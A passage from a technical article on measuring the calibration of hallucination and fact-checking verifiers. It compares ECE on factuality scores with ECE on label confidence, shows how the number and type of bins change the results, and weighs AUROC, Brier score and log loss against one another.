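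The two can differ widely. The invented verifier in the base-rate example gave every claim either 0.9 or 0.1 and had an AUROC of 0.9. Its confidence in its verdict is always 0.9, so its confidence AUROC is 0.5, the same as a constant verifier's. The study's confidence AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73 therefore don't measure how well the models find hallucinations. Balanced accuracy measures that better.

### How the two definitions disagree

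If p is the factuality score, the label confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is never below 0.5. The ECE described so far uses the factuality score. ECE on label confidence instead compares the mean confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts.

Guo and colleagues used the second definition for networks with many classes, and introductions such as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) teach it. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses the first for two classes and calls it binary-ECE. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) treats the two as separate notions of calibration. Both are still in use, since *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), which uses the first, appeared in the same month as the decision-model study.

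Suppose a verifier scores half the claims 0.9 and the other half 0.1. In the first group, 80% of the claims are factual, and in the second, none are.

| Group | Mean score | Factual share | Gap | Label confidence | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Scored 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The factuality scores are 0.1 too high in both groups, so ECE on the factuality score is 0.10. With label confidence, all the claims fall into one bin with a mean confidence of 0.9. The verdicts in that bin are correct (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 90% of the time, so ECE is 0. The verifier's overconfidence on claims it labels factual cancels its equal underconfidence on claims it labels non-factual.

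Let e be a bin's mean score and o its factual share. In a bin above 0.5, accuracy is o and confidence is e, so accuracy minus confidence is o − e. In a bin below 0.5, accuracy is 1 − o and confidence is 1 − e, so the difference is e − o. Label confidence combines each bin above 0.5 with its mirror image below 0.5. If the scores are too high in both, the negative difference from the upper bin offsets the positive difference from the lower one.

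If the scores are too extreme on both sides, the differences have the same sign and the two versions of ECE agree. With an even number of equal-width bins from 0 to 1, and no scores exactly on a bin border, ECE on label confidence can therefore be lower than ECE on the factuality score but never higher. In the ten-claim example, ECE is 0.13 on label confidence and 0.16 on the factuality score.

A change in base rate produces errors that cancel when ECE is computed on label confidence. The invented verifier from the base-rate example correctly labels 90% of true claims and 90% of false claims, so its ECE on label confidence is 0 at every base rate. It is 0 even at a base rate of 0.1, where ECE on the factuality score was 0.144 and the editor printed false claims because of the scores.

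The decision-model study also reports a calibration slope, calculated by predicting the true label from the log-odds of the score. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence. This measure would also miss the problem, because moving the base rate from 0.5 to 0.1 subtracts ln 9 from the correct log-odds of every claim. The best-fitting slope is still exactly 1, and only the intercept changes.

When gpt-6-luna checked responses for conflicts with a supplied source, it flagged about 98% of the 943 hallucinated responses, but also about 70% of the 1,732 clean ones. These rates imply that only about 43% of its flags were correct, compared with about 96% of its passes. A single bin of label confidence mixes both kinds of verdict, but someone who publishes whatever the model passes needs to know how reliable the passes are on their own.

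Label confidence suits some purposes, such as deciding when to use another model. In the same study, the best decision model for each type of hallucination gave the verdict unless its confidence was low, in which case a second model, and sometimes a third, took over. This improved balanced accuracy by 0.019 to 0.033 on three of the five types. Label confidence fits this task because the first model's uncertainty matters equally whichever verdict it rates more likely. The factuality score is better for an editor who prints some claims and checks the rest, because the editor treats the two verdicts differently.

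Neither definition exposes a useless verifier. A verifier that scores every claim 0.5 and always gives the same verdict has the same ECE under both definitions, and that ECE is 0 on balanced data. Any other constant score also gives the same ECE under both, because all the claims stay in one bin and there are no gaps from different bins to cancel.

### Verdicts coded as 1 or 0

Some verifiers return only a verdict, which the evaluator codes as a score of 1 for "factual" or 0 for "non-factual". Their ECE equals their error rate.

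Suppose that a verifier gives 1 to n₁ claims, of which w₁ are in fact non-factual, and 0 to n₀ claims, of which w₀ are in fact factual. In the bin containing the scores of 1, the mean score is 1 and the observed frequency is 1 − w₁/n₁, which leaves a gap of w₁/n₁. In the bin containing the scores of 0, the mean is 0 and the observed frequency is w₀/n₀, which is also the gap. Weighting each gap by the size of its bin gives

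$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{n_1}{N}\cdot\frac{w_1}{n_1} + \frac{n_0}{N}\cdot\frac{w_0}{n_0} = \frac{w_1 + w_0}{N}$$

This is the number of wrong verdicts divided by the number of claims. Any number of equal-width bins from two upwards gives the same answer, since 0 and 1 always fall into different bins and the bins between them are empty. (Equal-mass bins can put both verdicts into one bin, where the two kinds of mistake partly cancel.)

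Label confidence leads to the same result. Every claim has a confidence of 1, so the expected calibration error is the gap between 1 and the accuracy, which is the error rate. The Brier score also equals the error rate, because a wrong verdict contributes 1 and a correct one contributes 0.

Guan and colleagues scored FLAN-T5 both ways on the same claims, once with its probabilities and once with its verdicts coded as 1 or 0.

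| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, verdicts | ECE, probabilities | AUROC, verdicts | AUROC, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.938 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.939 | 0.982 |
| BoolQ-FV | 0.855 | 0.145 | 0.102 | 0.876 | 0.947 |
| FM2 | 0.820 | 0.180 | 0.082 | 0.819 | 0.895 |

Accuracy and the ECE of the verdicts add up to exactly 1 on all three datasets. On FM2, coding the verdicts more than doubles ECE although the model's answers haven't changed. AUROC falls because all claims with the same verdict now tie.

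Coding yes-or-no verdicts as 1 and 0 can lower ECE as well as raise it. The verifier that gave 0.51 to factual claims and 0.49 to non-factual ones had an ECE of 0.49. If its scores were rounded to 1 and 0, its ECE would be 0.

### Tables that mix verdicts with probabilities

A table that lists both kinds of verifier in one ECE column compares the accuracy of some with the calibration of others. Guan and colleagues' main results table does this, because ChatGPT gave them only verdicts. They warn that relying on verdicts alone may understate ChatGPT's performance on every measure except accuracy.

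On BoolQ-FV, mixing the two definitions reverses the order. FLAN-T5 appears better because its probabilities have an ECE of 0.102, while ChatGPT's verdicts have an ECE of 0.131. But FLAN-T5's verdicts have an ECE of 0.145, so ChatGPT is slightly ahead when both are judged on verdicts. That difference amounts to only about nine of the 613 claims, so it isn't strong evidence for ChatGPT. On FM2, FLAN-T5 is ahead either way, but its lead shrinks from 0.132 to 0.034 when both are judged on verdicts.

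ChatGPT's ECE and accuracy also add up to 1 on XsumFaith, SummEval and PubMedQA. On SciFact they add up to 1.045, possibly because some replies contained no valid answer and received a score of 0.5 instead of 0 or 1.

Adding ECE and accuracy can also reveal a verifier that returns probabilities but in effect answers only yes or no. Guan and colleagues tested a model that estimates the probability that the evidence implies the claim. Its ECE and accuracy add up to 1.000 on FEVER, 0.999 on BoolQ-FV and 1.000 on FM2, so its scores were probably almost always close to 0 or 1.

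Srey and colleagues note this problem with one of their baselines, Gen-Z, which makes the same comparison between two prompts as their own method but returns only the winner. Its average ECE and Brier score are both 0.396, and they say neither is directly comparable with the other methods' calibration.

In Hindi, Gen-Z has an ECE of 0.461 and the paper's own method has 0.060, although neither discriminates well (the AUROCs are 0.539 and 0.581). A verifier that guesses and can output only 0 or 1 has an ECE near 0.5 on balanced data, so most of the difference in ECE probably comes from the form of the output.

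For verdicts, accuracy is a plainer way to report the same information, but it treats all mistakes alike. In the ten-claim example, the verdicts are wrong on claims 4, 6 and 8. Printing claim 4 or 6 would cost the editor $10, while the mistake on claim 8 leads only to an unnecessary $2 check. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends instead reporting the average cost of the decisions, with a separate cost for each type of error.

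### What a paper has to state

A reader can reproduce an ECE only if the paper says which number went into the bins and which frequency it was compared with. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that such details were already unclear in the 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, which left open how to implement the bins and how to handle more than two classes.

Guan and colleagues describe their ECE as the difference between accuracy and average score, which doesn't settle which version they used. The earlier conclusion that LLaMA 7B's scores on FM2 without evidence averaged close to 0.5 holds under either version, because with an accuracy of 0.505 and an ECE of 0.067, its average label confidence could be at most 0.572.

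The paper also has to say whether the scores came from word probabilities, the model's own statement or a coded verdict. It should give the share of missing answers, the score they received and any adjustment to the scores. For methods that don't produce probabilities, Srey and colleagues rescaled the raw scores linearly to the range from 0 to 1. One extreme raw score can then shift all the other scores and change ECE. If the paper uses label confidence, it needs a rule for scores of exactly 0.5. In that case, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* keeps whichever answer the model gave.

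The number of bins doesn't fully describe the binning without their type, borders and range. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that half of the bins stay empty when confidence cannot fall below 0.5, as with any verifier that has two possible verdicts. For such a verifier, "ten equal-width confidence bins" could mean ten bins between 0 and 1, of which only five can contain claims, or ten bins between 0.5 and 1, which are half as wide and can all contain claims.

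Papers with several test sets should say whether they pooled the claims or averaged the separate ECEs. The decision-model study averages over datasets. Pooling would let scores that are too high on one dataset offset scores that are too low on another, so the pooled ECE is never higher than an average weighted by dataset size. Papers should also report each test set's base rate beside its ECE, so that readers can work out what ECE a constant verifier would get. Publishing every score with its label would let readers recompute ECE under either definition.

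## How the number of bins changes the result

Two evaluators with the same scores and labels can report different ECEs if one uses 10 bins and the other uses 20. Wide bins hide errors because scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low in the same bin. Narrow bins hold few statements, so chance moves the observed frequencies away from the scores and raises ECE even for a perfectly calibrated verifier. If ECE rises when bins are added, the increase can therefore reflect real miscalibration, noise, or both.

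### Cancellation in wide bins

A bin's contribution to ECE is its gap multiplied by its share of the test set. This equals the absolute value of the summed differences between score and label in that bin, divided by N:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\sum_{i\in m}(p_i-y_i)\right|$$

Suppose the differences between confidence and correctness sum to A in one bin and B in the next. The two bins contribute |A| + |B| to ECE when separate and |A + B| when merged. By the triangle inequality, |A + B| is never larger than |A| + |B|, so merging bins never raises ECE. It lowers ECE when A and B have opposite signs, because the errors offset each other, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

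In the ten-claim example, ECE doubles between one bin and ten:

| Equal-width bins | Summed differences in the occupied bins, from low scores to high | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −0.1, 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.2, −0.3, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.05, 0.15, −0.3, 0.3, 0.7, −0.1 | 0.16 |

Ten bins separate the two claims scored 0.95, which is slightly too low, from the two scored 0.85, which is much too high. With five bins, all four claims share a bin, so the first error cancels part of the second. Using more than ten bins doesn't change the result here, because each occupied bin already contains only one distinct score.

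The proof applies only when each wide bin combines whole narrow bins, as when 10 bins are merged into 5. Three bins can't be merged this way into two equal ones, and the ten claims have a lower ECE with three bins (0.08) than with two. This happens because the claims scored 0.35 and 0.65 share the middle bin, where their errors cancel completely.

The common choices of 10 and 15 bins don't nest either, so ECE can move in either direction between them. For the agreement signal that Ghosh and colleagues tested, the change was small, from 0.0680 with 10 bins to 0.0704 with 15. (Their other figure for the same answers, 0.0427, must come from a different calculation.)

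The change can also be very large. On balanced data, a verifier that scores every factual claim 0.53 and every non-factual one 0.47 separates the two perfectly, so its AUROC is 1.

| Equal-width bins | Border between 0.47 and 0.53? | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 0 |
| 10 | Yes, at 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 15 | No | 0 |
| 20 | Yes, at 0.5 | 0.47 |

With 5 or 15 bins, all the claims fall into the middle bin, where the mean score and the observed frequency are both 0.5. With 10 or 20, the two groups are in separate bins and each has a gap of 0.47. The higher value is the right one, since every claim scored 0.53 is factual. (ECE on label confidence is 0.47 with any number of bins, because every verdict has a confidence of 0.53 and every verdict is correct.)

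Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that for any fixed set of bins and any verifier whose scores vary continuously, there is a dataset on which the binned error is 0 but the true error is at least 0.49. In each bin, the scores are far too high for half of the data and far too low for the other half, so the errors cancel out.

They also looked for hidden error in a real image classifier, after recalibrating it with Platt scaling. They measured its calibration on 25,000 images with different numbers of equal-mass bins. With 15 bins the error was about 0.02, and with more bins it was at least twice that. Each of the 15 bins held well over 1,000 images, so noise was low and the increase was statistically significant. (They averaged squared gaps and took the square root, but found the same pattern with ECE.)

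Errors cancel within a bin only when some predictions are overconfident and others are underconfident. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested a version of Laya, a small open decision model, and found it underconfident in every occupied bin. Its ECE was 0.214 with 10, 15 or 20 equal-width bins and also with equal-mass bins. This equals its accuracy minus its mean confidence, so a single bin would have given the same result.

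### Sampling noise in narrow bins

Even a perfectly calibrated verifier has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. If ten claims each have a 0.75 chance of being factual, the observed frequency can be 0.7 or 0.8 but never 0.75. This difference adds to the ECE, and chance errors in different bins can't cancel each other out.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose a verifier is perfectly calibrated and its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With M equal-width bins and N statements, each bin holds about N/M statements. In a bin with mean score e, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of roughly

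$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{N/M}}$$

If the deviation is approximately normal, its average absolute size is √(2/π), or about 0.798, times the standard deviation. The average of √(e(1 − e)) over scores from 0 to 1 is π/8, or about 0.393. Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{expected ECE} \approx 0.798\times 0.393\times\sqrt{\frac{M}{N}} = 0.313\sqrt{\frac{M}{N}}$$

The noise floor is the ECE to expect from a perfectly calibrated verifier. Doubling the number of bins raises the noise floor by about 41%, and halving the noise floor requires four times as many statements.

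| Statements | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins | Constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 191 | 0.051 | 0.072 | 0.101 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.044 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

The first row has the same number of claims as SciFact, where FLAN-T5 had an ECE of 0.111. Guan and colleagues used 20 bins. With that many bins and claims, a perfectly calibrated verifier with evenly spread scores would have an ECE of about 0.101.

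FLAN-T5's own noise floor is probably much lower. The formula assumes that the scores are evenly spread, that the statements are independent and that each bin holds enough of them for the normal approximation. Scores crowded near 0 and 1 break the first assumption in two ways. They leave many bins empty, and frequencies vary less when nearly every statement in a bin has the same label. For any spread of scores, the noise floor is approximately

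$$0.798\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\sqrt{\frac{e_m(1-e_m)}{n_m}}$$

If half of the 191 scores were 0.95 and the other half 0.05, a perfectly calibrated verifier would have an average ECE of only 0.018 from chance alone. FLAN-T5's AUROC of 0.953 on SciFact suggests that many of its scores were near 0 or 1. If so, most of its ECE is real miscalibration, but a reader can't tell how much without the scores.

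### A constant can beat the true probabilities

The last column of the table shows why noise also affects the ranking of verifiers. A constant verifier gives every claim the same score, so all the claims fall in one bin and chance affects only one frequency. On a random sample from balanced data, the standard deviation of that frequency is 0.5/√N, which gives an expected ECE of about 0.4/√N for any number of equal-width bins.

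Suppose the claims' true probabilities of being factual are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a verifier reports each of them exactly. Its AUROC is 0.833 and its Brier score is 0.167, the best possible with the available information. A verifier that always answers 0.5 scores 0.5 and 0.25. But on 1,000 claims with 20 bins, the exact verifier's expected ECE is 0.044 and the constant verifier's is 0.013. The constant verifier has the lower expected ECE with two or more bins.

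Both ECE values approach zero as the test set grows, but the ratio between them stays at about 3.5 for 20 bins. A larger test set therefore doesn't change which verifier has the lower ECE, although it makes the difference too small to matter. But if the constant verifier is even slightly miscalibrated, such as by answering 0.52 on perfectly balanced data, it will eventually have the higher ECE as the test set grows.

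*Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts* (Lu, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of this result. The ECE of the true probabilities is proportional to √(M/N), and the ECE of the constant is proportional to 1/√N.

They also show that the number of bins can reverse a ranking of real classifiers. They saved versions of several image classifiers during training, applied temperature scaling to each and measured calibration on 10,000 test images. The versions with better predictions tended to have higher ECEs with 20 equal-mass bins but lower ECEs with 2,000.

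With 2,000 bins, each bin holds five images, so most of the measured error is noise. The noise is smaller for a classifier that is right with high confidence, because its √(e(1 − e)) is smaller. ECE with very many bins therefore partly measures how good the predictions are. With one statement per bin, ECE is the average distance between score and label. For the ten claims, this distance is 0.33, which is twice the ECE with ten equal-width bins and equal to the verifier's MacroCE. The average distance penalises a constant score of 0.5 but, like MacroCE, it also favours rounding scores to 0 or 1.

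### Equal-mass bins and tied scores

Equal-mass bins handle clustered scores better than equal-width bins. If 90% of a verifier's scores lie between 0.9 and 1, ten equal-width bins put those statements into one bin, where their errors can cancel. The other nine bins share the remaining 10%, so their frequencies are noisy. With equal-mass bins, the evaluator sorts the statements by score and splits the list into groups of equal size. Nine of the ten bins then fall between 0.9 and 1, and no bin is nearly empty.

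Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) compared equal-width and equal-mass bins by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted curves to the scores and accuracy of ten image classifiers, then used the curves to generate artificial data for which they could calculate the true calibration error. Estimates from equal-mass bins were closer to the true error than estimates from equal-width bins on all three image datasets.

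Equal-mass bins can produce a misleading ECE when many claims have the same score. Take 1,000 claims, half of them factual, and a verifier that always answers 0.5. Because all the scores are tied, many sorting programs leave the claims in the order of the file. If the file lists the factual claims first, five of the ten bins contain only factual claims and the other five only non-factual ones. The gap between the average score and the fraction of factual claims is then 0.5 in every bin, so ECE is 0.5 instead of 0.

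Shuffling the file first would give an ECE of about 0.04, all of it noise. Keeping tied scores together gives 0. A reader who sees "ten equal-mass bins" in a paper can't tell which of these procedures produced the number. The ECE of 0.5 comes from the order of the file, so it shouldn't be read as a penalty for a useless verifier. The same error can affect any verifier whose scores repeat.

Verifiers commonly give many statements the same score. The package detector gave nearly all its flags a probability of 0.97, yes-or-no verdicts have only two possible scores, and missing answers often get 0.5 by default. The simplest remedy is to convert the cuts into score thresholds, so that all statements with the same score fall into the same bin. The bins will then hold unequal numbers of statements, and a verifier that always gives the same score will have only one bin.

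### Balancing cancellation against noise

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, a single-author preprint, shows how the two effects limit any attempt to measure calibration. The analysis uses label confidence and assumes that miscalibration changes gradually. If two confidence values differ by 0.1, the gap between confidence and accuracy can differ by at most L × 0.1. For a verifier with error rate ε:

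- Cancellation can hide an error of up to about L/M, which shrinks as the number of bins grows.
- Noise adds about √(εM/N), which grows with the number of bins.

The two are equal when M = (L²N/ε)^(1/3), and the remaining error is then about (Lε/N)^(1/3). Wang's main result is that no method, with or without bins, does substantially better in the worst case. The proof requires most scores to lie near 1 − ε and leaves a logarithmic factor unresolved.

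Because of the cube root, halving the limit for calibration takes eight times as many labelled statements, whereas halving the uncertainty in accuracy takes four times as many. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Wang puts the limit at about 0.028 for calibration and 0.006 for accuracy.

For FLAN-T5 on FM2, with 1,380 claims, an error rate of 0.18 and L set to 1, the formulas give about 20 bins and a limit of 0.051. Golden evidence raised FLAN-T5's ECE on this dataset by 0.015, which is well below the limit. Under Wang's rule, the two set-ups would therefore count as tied on ECE, although golden evidence clearly improved AUROC.

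The limit is only a rough guide because it describes the worst case, omits a constant factor, and depends on L, which is a guess unless someone estimates it. Two verifiers tested on the same claims also share some of their noise, so the difference between their values is more precise than either value alone.

Wang also argues that Guo and colleagues' famous CIFAR-100 result, an ECE of 0.012 after temperature scaling, is too small to measure. The simpler noise-floor formula supports this, since it gives an ECE of 0.012 for a perfectly calibrated network with evenly spread confidence, 10,000 test images and 15 bins. The published value is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, but ECE values at that level can't show which of two networks is better calibrated.

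The sweep method of Roelofs and colleagues chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more, one at a time, for as long as the observed frequencies never fall from one bin to the next, then uses the last number of bins that met this condition. The reasoning is that a sensible classifier should be right more often when its confidence is higher, so a falling frequency probably means the bins have become too small.

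They tested the sweep method by using it to choose among three ways of recalibrating a classifier. For each of ten classifiers, they estimated which way gave the lowest true error. Choosing by ordinary ECE led to the same choice for three classifiers, and choosing by the sweep method did so for seven. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) used the sweep method for all its calibration measurements on 30 language models.

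The sweep method is less accurate for perfectly calibrated models. In the simulations, four bins or fewer would be best for these models, but the method uses more, so it overstates their error. Its result also depends on how tied scores are ordered. For example, a verifier that always answers 0.5 on balanced data can get an ECE of 0 or 0.5. If the file lists factual claims first, the test fails at two bins, which leaves one bin and an ECE of 0. If the file lists non-factual claims first, the test passes at every step until each claim has its own bin, and ECE is 0.5.

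Another approach, the debiased estimator from weather forecasting, subtracts an estimate of the noise from each bin's squared gap. In a perfectly calibrated bin, the squared gap averages about e(1 − e)/n because of noise, where n is the number of statements in the bin. After the subtraction, some bins are slightly negative and others slightly positive, so the noise largely cancels across bins. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of statements the debiased estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas without the correction it grows in proportion to the number of bins. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the debiased estimator was more accurate than the sweep method for perfectly calibrated models but less accurate for realistic ones with small samples.

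Corrections to ECE cannot make up for a small test set. Roelofs and colleagues found that, with evenly spread scores, miscalibration had to exceed 0.10 to be detected reliably with fewer than 500 statements, and detecting 0.02 took more than 10,000. They measured error as the square root of the average squared gap, which gives somewhat larger values than ECE, but ECE has the same problem.

### One decision model under five binning rules

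The number of bins often changes the value of ECE without changing the ranking. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested the original Laya model on 1,065 questions that a language model had written and labelled. They divided the questions into four groups by type and number of answer options, recalibrated each group separately, and computed ECE on label confidence under five binning rules. The table gives the ECE averaged over the four groups.

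| Scores | 5 equal-width | 10 equal-width | 15 equal-width | 20 equal-width | 10 equal-mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.133 | 0.143 | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.141 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.116 | 0.105 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.091 |

Temperature scaling has the lowest ECE under every binning rule and the original scores have the highest, so a developer choosing between the three would make the same choice each time. The size of the improvement depends on the rule. Temperature scaling cuts ECE by 51% with 5 equal-width bins, 42% with 20 and 35% with 10 equal-mass bins. Comparing ECE values between papers is riskier still, because the papers may use different bins. Temperature scaling's ECE of 0.090 with 20 bins is close to isotonic regression's 0.096 with 5.

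When the number of bins increased from 5 to 20, ECE rose by 0.023 before recalibration and by 0.025 after temperature scaling. We can't tell from the table how much of the increase was hidden error and how much was noise. Noise is a strong candidate because the smallest group has only 25 questions but counts for a quarter of the average. In a simulation with 10 bins, Khan and Misri found that a perfectly calibrated model would sometimes have an ECE as high as 0.195 on those 25 questions, which is higher than Laya's 0.154.

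More bins also can't undo cancellation between statements with the same score. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with 12 options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five. With all the questions pooled, ECE was 0.073, about half the unweighted group average of 0.143. Weighting the published group values by size lowers that average to 0.107, so cancellation accounts for about half of the difference. The rest comes from giving small groups as much weight as large ones, although Khan and Misri attribute the difference to cancellation.

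The pooled value also led to a bad correction. Some groups of questions needed opposite adjustments, so no single temperature could suit them all, and applying one to every question raised the pooled ECE from 0.073 to 0.173.

The number of bins is least likely to change a ranking when the methods' ECEs are far apart. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) compares methods for estimating how confident AI agents should be, using 5, 8, 10, 15 and 20 bins of both types, and reports that the ranking is robust. In one set of results with equal-mass bins, the paper's own method had an ECE between 0.10 and 0.15, while a method based on stated confidence stayed at 0.45. No reasonable number of bins would reverse that order. A second competitor was much closer to the paper's method, at 0.16 to 0.17.

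### Reporting the noise floor

A single ECE is easier to interpret beside values for several numbers of bins. Nested counts, such as 5, 10 and 20, work best because splitting bins never lowers ECE. If ECE barely changes, neither effect matters much over that range, but if it rises sharply, the evaluator needs the noise floor to judge whether the extra error is real. Choosing the main number of bins in advance prevents the evaluator from picking the most flattering one. Nandakishore chose 15 before fitting any recalibration, though after a first run that checked the model's published results.

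The noise floor doesn't require the assumption of evenly spread scores. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *TypedBench*, a benchmark for decision models, estimate it from the scores themselves:

1. Keep every score and throw away the real labels.
2. Give each statement a random new label, with a probability of being factual equal to its score. The scores are now perfectly calibrated by construction.
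3. Compute ECE with the same bins as before.
4. Repeat this 200 times and average the results.

Their scores are label confidences, so the random label is whether the verdict is correct. They then divide the real ECE by this average. A perfectly calibrated model has a ratio of about 1 on average and can reach about 1.5 by chance. The ratio was above 1 for almost every model on almost every question, and often several times higher, which is much better evidence of miscalibration than ECE alone.

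For the ten-claim example, we can calculate exactly that a perfectly calibrated verifier with the same scores would have an average ECE of 0.215 with ten bins. The actual verifier's ECE is 0.16, which gives a ratio of about 0.75, so the ten claims provide no evidence that it is miscalibrated. The gap of 0.35 among the claims scored 0.85, which looked like its worst fault, comes from only two claims.

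An interval shows how much ECE would vary with a different sample of statements. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets of the same size from the original one, with repeats allowed, and computes ECE for each. Khan and Misri's interval for the pooled ECE of 0.073 runs from 0.062 to 0.103. It extends much further above the value than below it, probably because resampling adds noise to that already in the original sample, which pushes ECE up. For the same reason, an interval that excludes zero doesn't prove miscalibration and can't replace the noise floor.

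Statements from the same document need to stay together in the bootstrap. Nandakishore's 2,000 decisions came from 400 cases with five questions each, so he resampled whole cases. Treating the decisions as independent would have made the intervals too narrow. Claims from the same paragraph also need to stay together, because a verifier that misreads one passage can misjudge them all.

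## Measures that expose a useless verifier, and what each misses

Better binning makes ECE more reliable, but a verifier that gives every claim the base rate still gets an ECE near 0. A measure that replaces or supplements ECE should give this constant verifier a recognisably bad value and shouldn't depend on bins. AUROC meets both requirements, because it is 0.5 for any constant verifier at any base rate and needs only comparisons between pairs of claims.

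### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so anyone acting on a score of 0.95 can't tell from AUROC whether it means a 95% probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model could inflate all its confidences by the same amount without changing its AUROC.

Suppose an editor has to publish or withhold each claim and can't check any of them. Withholding a true claim costs 1, and publishing a false one costs 9. If a claim has probability p of being true, publishing it costs 9(1 − p) on average and withholding it costs p. Publishing is cheaper when

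$$9(1-p) < p, \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.9$$

The editor therefore publishes a claim scored 0.95. If only 75% of claims with that score are true, the average loss from publishing one is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, compared with 0.75 from withholding it.

Suppose two verifiers sort 200 claims, half of them true, into the same two groups of 100. The upper group has 75 true claims and the lower group has 25. An overconfident verifier scores the groups 0.95 and 0.05, while a calibrated one scores them 0.75 and 0.25. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. With the overconfident verifier, the editor publishes the upper group and withholds the lower one. The 25 false claims published add 225 to the editor's loss and the 25 true claims withheld add 25, for a total of 250. With the calibrated verifier, no claim reaches 0.9, so the editor withholds everything and the loss is only 100.

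*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) sets out Hand's 2009 result that, for a calibrated verifier, AUROC reflects the average loss from decisions over many thresholds, distributed like the verifier's own scores. Comparing two verifiers by AUROC can therefore mean judging them under different assumptions about how bad each type of error is, although for the editor this is the same whichever verifier they use.

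### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if reporting a claim's true probability does at least as well on average as reporting any other score. It is strictly proper if every other score does worse on average. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper.

Suppose a claim has probability q of being factual and the verifier gives it a score of s. The expected squared difference is (s − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on s, and the first is 0 only when s equals q. For log loss, the expected value and its slope are

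$$-q\ln s-(1-q)\ln(1-s), \qquad -\frac{q}{s}+\frac{1-q}{1-s}$$

The slope is negative when s is below q and positive when s is above it, so the minimum is again at s = q.

This is why a verifier can't gain on average by hiding information. Suppose the evidence gives half the claims a 0.9 chance of being factual and the other half a 0.1 chance. Reporting those probabilities gives an expected Brier score of 0.09 and a log loss of 0.325. Reporting 0.5 for every claim raises them to 0.25 and 0.693. In general, replacing the true probabilities with their average raises the expected Brier score by the variance of the probabilities, here 0.4² = 0.16. Both measures score each claim separately, so errors can't cancel within a bin.

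The table adds a constant verifier to the editor's 200 claims.

| Verifier | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss | Editor's cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (0.95 and 0.05) | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.2275 | 0.787 | 1.25 |
| Calibrated (0.75 and 0.25) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.562 | 0.50 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

The Brier score and log loss both rank the calibrated verifier first, but they rank the other two differently. The Brier score puts the overconfident verifier ahead of the constant one, although the overconfident one costs this editor two and a half times as much. Both scores are proper, which guarantees that the true probabilities score best on average but doesn't determine how two flawed verifiers rank.

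The measures disagree because they cover different thresholds. If penalties are rescaled so that publishing a false claim has a penalty of c and withholding a true one has a penalty of 1 − c, the best threshold is c. A false claim scored s gets published at every threshold up to s, so its total penalty is the integral of c from 0 to s. This is s²/2, or half the squared difference between the score and 0. A true claim likewise adds (1 − s)²/2. The Brier score is therefore twice the average penalty when every threshold from 0 to 1 counts equally. (Flores and colleagues state the result without the factor of 2, which doesn't affect rankings.) Log loss weights each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 11 at 0.9, so it gives more weight to decisions where one mistake is much worse than the other.

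Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that the Brier score averages over thresholds no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over a plausible range. If the editor's threshold lies between 0.8 and 0.95, the average rescaled cost is 0.125 for the overconfident verifier and 0.0625 for the other two, which correctly ranks the overconfident verifier last.

Few researchers report the Brier score or log loss. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found the Brier score in fewer than 15% and log loss in fewer than 5%.

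### When one class dominates

The Brier score is often criticized for looking good when nearly all the claims are of one kind, and the raw score does have this problem. A verifier that always outputs the base rate b has a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 on balanced data but 0.0099 when 99% of the claims are factual. On the XsumFaith summaries, of which 7% are faithful, such a verifier gets 0.065. The verifier in the ten-claim example gets a worse score, 0.1865, although it can tell many true claims from false ones.

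The remedy is to divide by the constant's value. The Brier skill score is

$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{Brier}}{b(1-b)}$$

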